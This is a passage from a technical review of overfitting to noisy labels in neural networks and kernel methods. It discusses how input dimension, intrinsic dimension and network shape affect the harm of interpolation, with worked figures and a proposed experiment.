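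In networks without biases, high dimension alone does not make overfitting harmless. If the network has two hidden units, fitting a single −1 label requires one unit with a negative output weight. The other unit is inactive on half the sphere, where the output is therefore at most zero, so the clean error is at least 50% in every dimension. For wider networks and orthogonal inputs, Kornowski and colleagues construct KKT points with an error of at least 49.9% when ten labels are flipped.

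Between d = 1 and d of order n², there are experiments but no theorems. Kornowski and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on datasets of 500 and 2,000 points, with noise level p from 5% to 50%, for 20,000 passes through the data. When d was small relative to n, the clean error was nearly linear in p. As d rose relative to n, the error gradually fell towards zero, first at low noise. When p was close to one half, it stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions they tried. With 500 points, changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units or adding a layer had little effect.

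A linear rule reproduces this pattern and suggests that n² is more than necessary. Fit the labels exactly with an intercept plus the smallest coefficient vector, using Gaussian inputs with d > n. For large n, the intercept is close to the mean label, 1 − 2p, and the remaining coefficients add noise of variance 4p(1 − p)·n/(d − n) to each prediction. The clean error is the probability that this noise outweighs the intercept. For n = 500, it is:

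| Dimension d | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 33% | 42% |
| 2,000 | 1.0% | 22% | 36% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.001% | 2.9% | 19% |

The theorem for networks would require a dimension of at least order 250,000 here, before constants and logarithms. For the linear rule, the error vanishes for any fixed p below one half if d/n grows without limit. It is not known whether networks behave the same way, or what happens in any constant dimension above 1. Karhadkar and colleagues noted in 2026 that almost all work on benign overfitting in networks still concerns dimensions well above the sample size.

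### The smallest and the typical network

One result covers deep networks in moderate dimension, but only for an unusual training rule. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) considers networks whose inputs, weights and outputs are all binary. The rule selects either the interpolating network with the fewest weights or a network drawn at random from all parameter settings that fit the data. A fixed, smaller network generates the true labels, and a share p of them is flipped.

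If labels are flipped with probability p, independently of the inputs, the error against fresh noisy labels tends to 2p(1 − p) and the clean error tends to p, as for 1-NN with constant noise. This requires a sample much larger than d²·log d and, for uniform inputs, much smaller than 2^(d/2). For d = 100, these bounds are about 66,000 and 10^15 points.

A counting argument explains the limit. Recording which labels are flipped takes H(p) bits per label, or 0.47 bits at p = 10%. Harel and colleagues show that a network can memorise the flips with about n·H(p) binary weights, so there are roughly 2^(nH(p)) candidates of that size. Consider a fixed candidate that disagrees with the true labels on a share q of inputs. It fits the data only if it disagrees at exactly the pn flipped points, which has probability

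q^(pn) · (1 − q)^((1−p)n).

This probability is largest at q = p, where it equals 2^(-nH(p)), just enough for one of the candidates to succeed. With n = 1,000 and p = 10%, it is about 2^53 times smaller at q = 20% than at q = p, and 2^30 times smaller at q = 5%. The smallest interpolating network is therefore almost certain to have a clean error near p. If the flips can depend on the inputs, the argument gives only an upper bound of 1 − 2^(-H(p)) on the noisy error, which is 28% at p = 10% instead of 18%.

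A larger network can interpolate the data harmlessly by following the true rule everywhere except at the training inputs whose labels were flipped, which it lists individually. Each entry in the list takes up to d bits. For d = 100 and p = 10%, that is up to 10 bits per training label instead of 0.47, so the preference for small networks excludes this solution.

The theorem requires a depth of at least 16 and a width above n^(3/4), or about 3,800 units for 60,000 examples before logarithmic factors. Harel and colleagues concede that this may be impractical. *Deep lifts* (2026) extends the study of randomly drawn networks to regression in which an adversary changes a share ε of the labels by a bounded amount. For a network whose width W is much larger than that of the network that generates the true labels, its risk bound levels off at order W·ε, up to logarithms. This level falls with ε but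 grows with W, so the bound is weak for very wide networks.

### Experiments with label noise

Mallinar and colleagues (2022) ran their experiments before these theorems were proved, and the results prompted several of them. They trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional image network, to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, with up to 90% of the labels corrupted, and into animals and vehicles, with up to 50% corrupted. When the network fitted every training label, the clean test error approached a straight line in the noise level as n grew. The slope was about one, so 20% wrong labels led to roughly 20% wrong predictions.

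The same happened in a much easier problem, where the inputs lay on a sphere in ten-dimensional space and the true label was always +1. When some labels were wrong, a three-layer network failed to learn this constant even with 360,000 examples.

Stopping training early removed most of the harm. When Mallinar and colleagues chose the stopping time by cross-validation on photographs of the house numbers 0 and 1, the clean error approached zero as n grew, even with substantial noise. Training to interpolation on the same data gave the straight line again. In a regression problem on a four-dimensional sphere, with a constant target and noise variance 1, the test risk fell almost to its optimum of 1 early in training. It started to rise when the training error dropped below 1, where the network must be fitting noise.

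These experiments give good evidence that fitting noise harms ordinary networks, but little about the effect of dimension, because the image experiments varied the sample size and the noise but not the number of pixels. Mallinar and colleagues list the effect of dimension as something still to be disentangled.

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports experiments that did vary the dimension. A transformer can classify a query using labelled examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Here "overfitting" means reproducing the wrong labels among those examples. When only the examples' labels were noisy, the model still classified queries well in nearly every configuration, but reaching this state took longer in higher dimensions. When the query labels were noisy too, high dimension could make the model collapse if the distance between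 the classes stayed the same.

High dimension can hurt in this way even when all labels are correct. For example, a classifier can separate two Gaussian clouds, centred on opposite sides of the origin and each at distance 2 from it, by averaging 20 labelled points to estimate the direction between them. Its error is about 4% in 20 dimensions and 35% in 2,000, while the best possible error is 2.3% in both. The error rises because the extra coordinates carry no signal but add noise to the estimated direction.

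### Which dimension counts

A 28-by-28 image has 784 coordinates, but most settings of the pixels look like static. Images of digits may lie near a surface of much lower dimension, and the dimension of that surface is called the intrinsic dimension of the data. Mallinar and colleagues' formula predicts an excess risk of about σ²/d for the Laplace kernel, where d is the intrinsic dimension. That is 0.13% of σ² for d = 784 but 6.7% for d = 15.

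The number of coordinates cannot matter by itself. Adding a thousand coordinates that are always zero leaves every distance unchanged, so nearest-neighbour rules and the Gaussian and Laplace kernels make the same predictions. A network's weights on those coordinates also have no effect on its output. In Barzilai and colleagues' experiment on a sphere, the best exponent likewise matched the dimension of the surface.

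Small random variation in the extra coordinates does matter. Suppose each input has N additional coordinates of variance v, unrelated to the labels. They add about 2Nv to the squared distance between any two different inputs. A Gaussian kernel then multiplies every similarity between different inputs by c = exp(−2Nv/γ²), while the similarity of an input to itself remains 1. If N is much larger than n, the interpolant is close to

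k₀(x, X)(K₀ + ρI)^(-1) y, with ρ = (1 − c)/c,

where k₀ and K₀ use only the original coordinates. This is ridge regression. At Nv = 0.05γ², the hidden penalty ρ is about 0.11, although the extra coordinates add only 0.1γ² to each squared distance. Pixel noise could therefore make interpolation safer for images that lie close to a low-dimensional surface. As Li and colleagues point out, Liang and Rakhlin's guarantee for n close to d also relies on low-dimensional structure in the data.

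Some rules also depend on a third dimension, that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) measures how often a new input falls within the convex hull of the training inputs, the region they enclose. (The paper calls this "interpolation", which is unrelated to fitting labels.) Its simulations show that the training set must grow exponentially with this third dimension to keep new inputs falling inside the hull as often, even if the data lie on a curve. The triangulation rule predicts from labels only inside the hull. On a curve that winds through 100 dimensions, the nearest neighbour would be close after a modest number of points, but most new inputs could still fall outside the hull.

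Evidence from real images does not yet settle whether the number of pixels or the intrinsic dimension of the data determines how much harm kernels and networks suffer from interpolating noise. Mallinar and colleagues found that a Gaussian kernel was more sensitive to label noise than a Laplace kernel on MNIST, but that its overfitting was not catastrophic, which they attributed to the large number of pixels. A low intrinsic dimension would also explain this result. Their estimate of the Gaussian kernel's risk grows like n^(2/d), where n is the number of images and d is the dimension, so for d = 15 it less than doubles between 600 and 60,000 images.

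### Separating dimension from shape

Kornowski and colleagues varied the dimension without controlling the shape of the trained fit, which could change with it. Haas and colleagues changed the shape by adding a high-frequency wave to the activation function, but only for points on a circle. An experiment to separate the effects of dimension and shape would vary them independently.

The wave's frequency sets the width of the spikes, so an experiment could control that width directly. One could place 1,000 points on surfaces of dimension 2, 5 and 10, where the spacing is about 0.03, 0.25 and 0.5, and let the target depend on a single direction. One set of networks would have spikes half as wide as the spacing, a second would have spikes of the same absolute width whatever the surface's dimension, and a third would use plain ReLU.

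Higher dimension also makes the target harder to learn, so the harm from noise must be measured separately. Each network could be trained twice on the same inputs, once with clean labels and once with noisy ones, and the mean squared difference between the two fits would measure the effect of the noise. The rough volume calculation predicts that this difference should be about 25%, 3% and 0.1% of the noise variance in the first set of networks as dimension increases. A fall of that size would show that dimension reduces the harm even when the relative width of the spikes stays the same. If the harm did not change with dimension in the first set but fell in the plain ReLU networks, the benefit of dimension would come from a change in the shape of their fit.

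The same test could use images from a generator with a known number of inputs, which fixes the intrinsic dimension. Adding blank pixels and then faint random ones would separate the effect of the number of coordinates from that of the number of directions in which the data vary.
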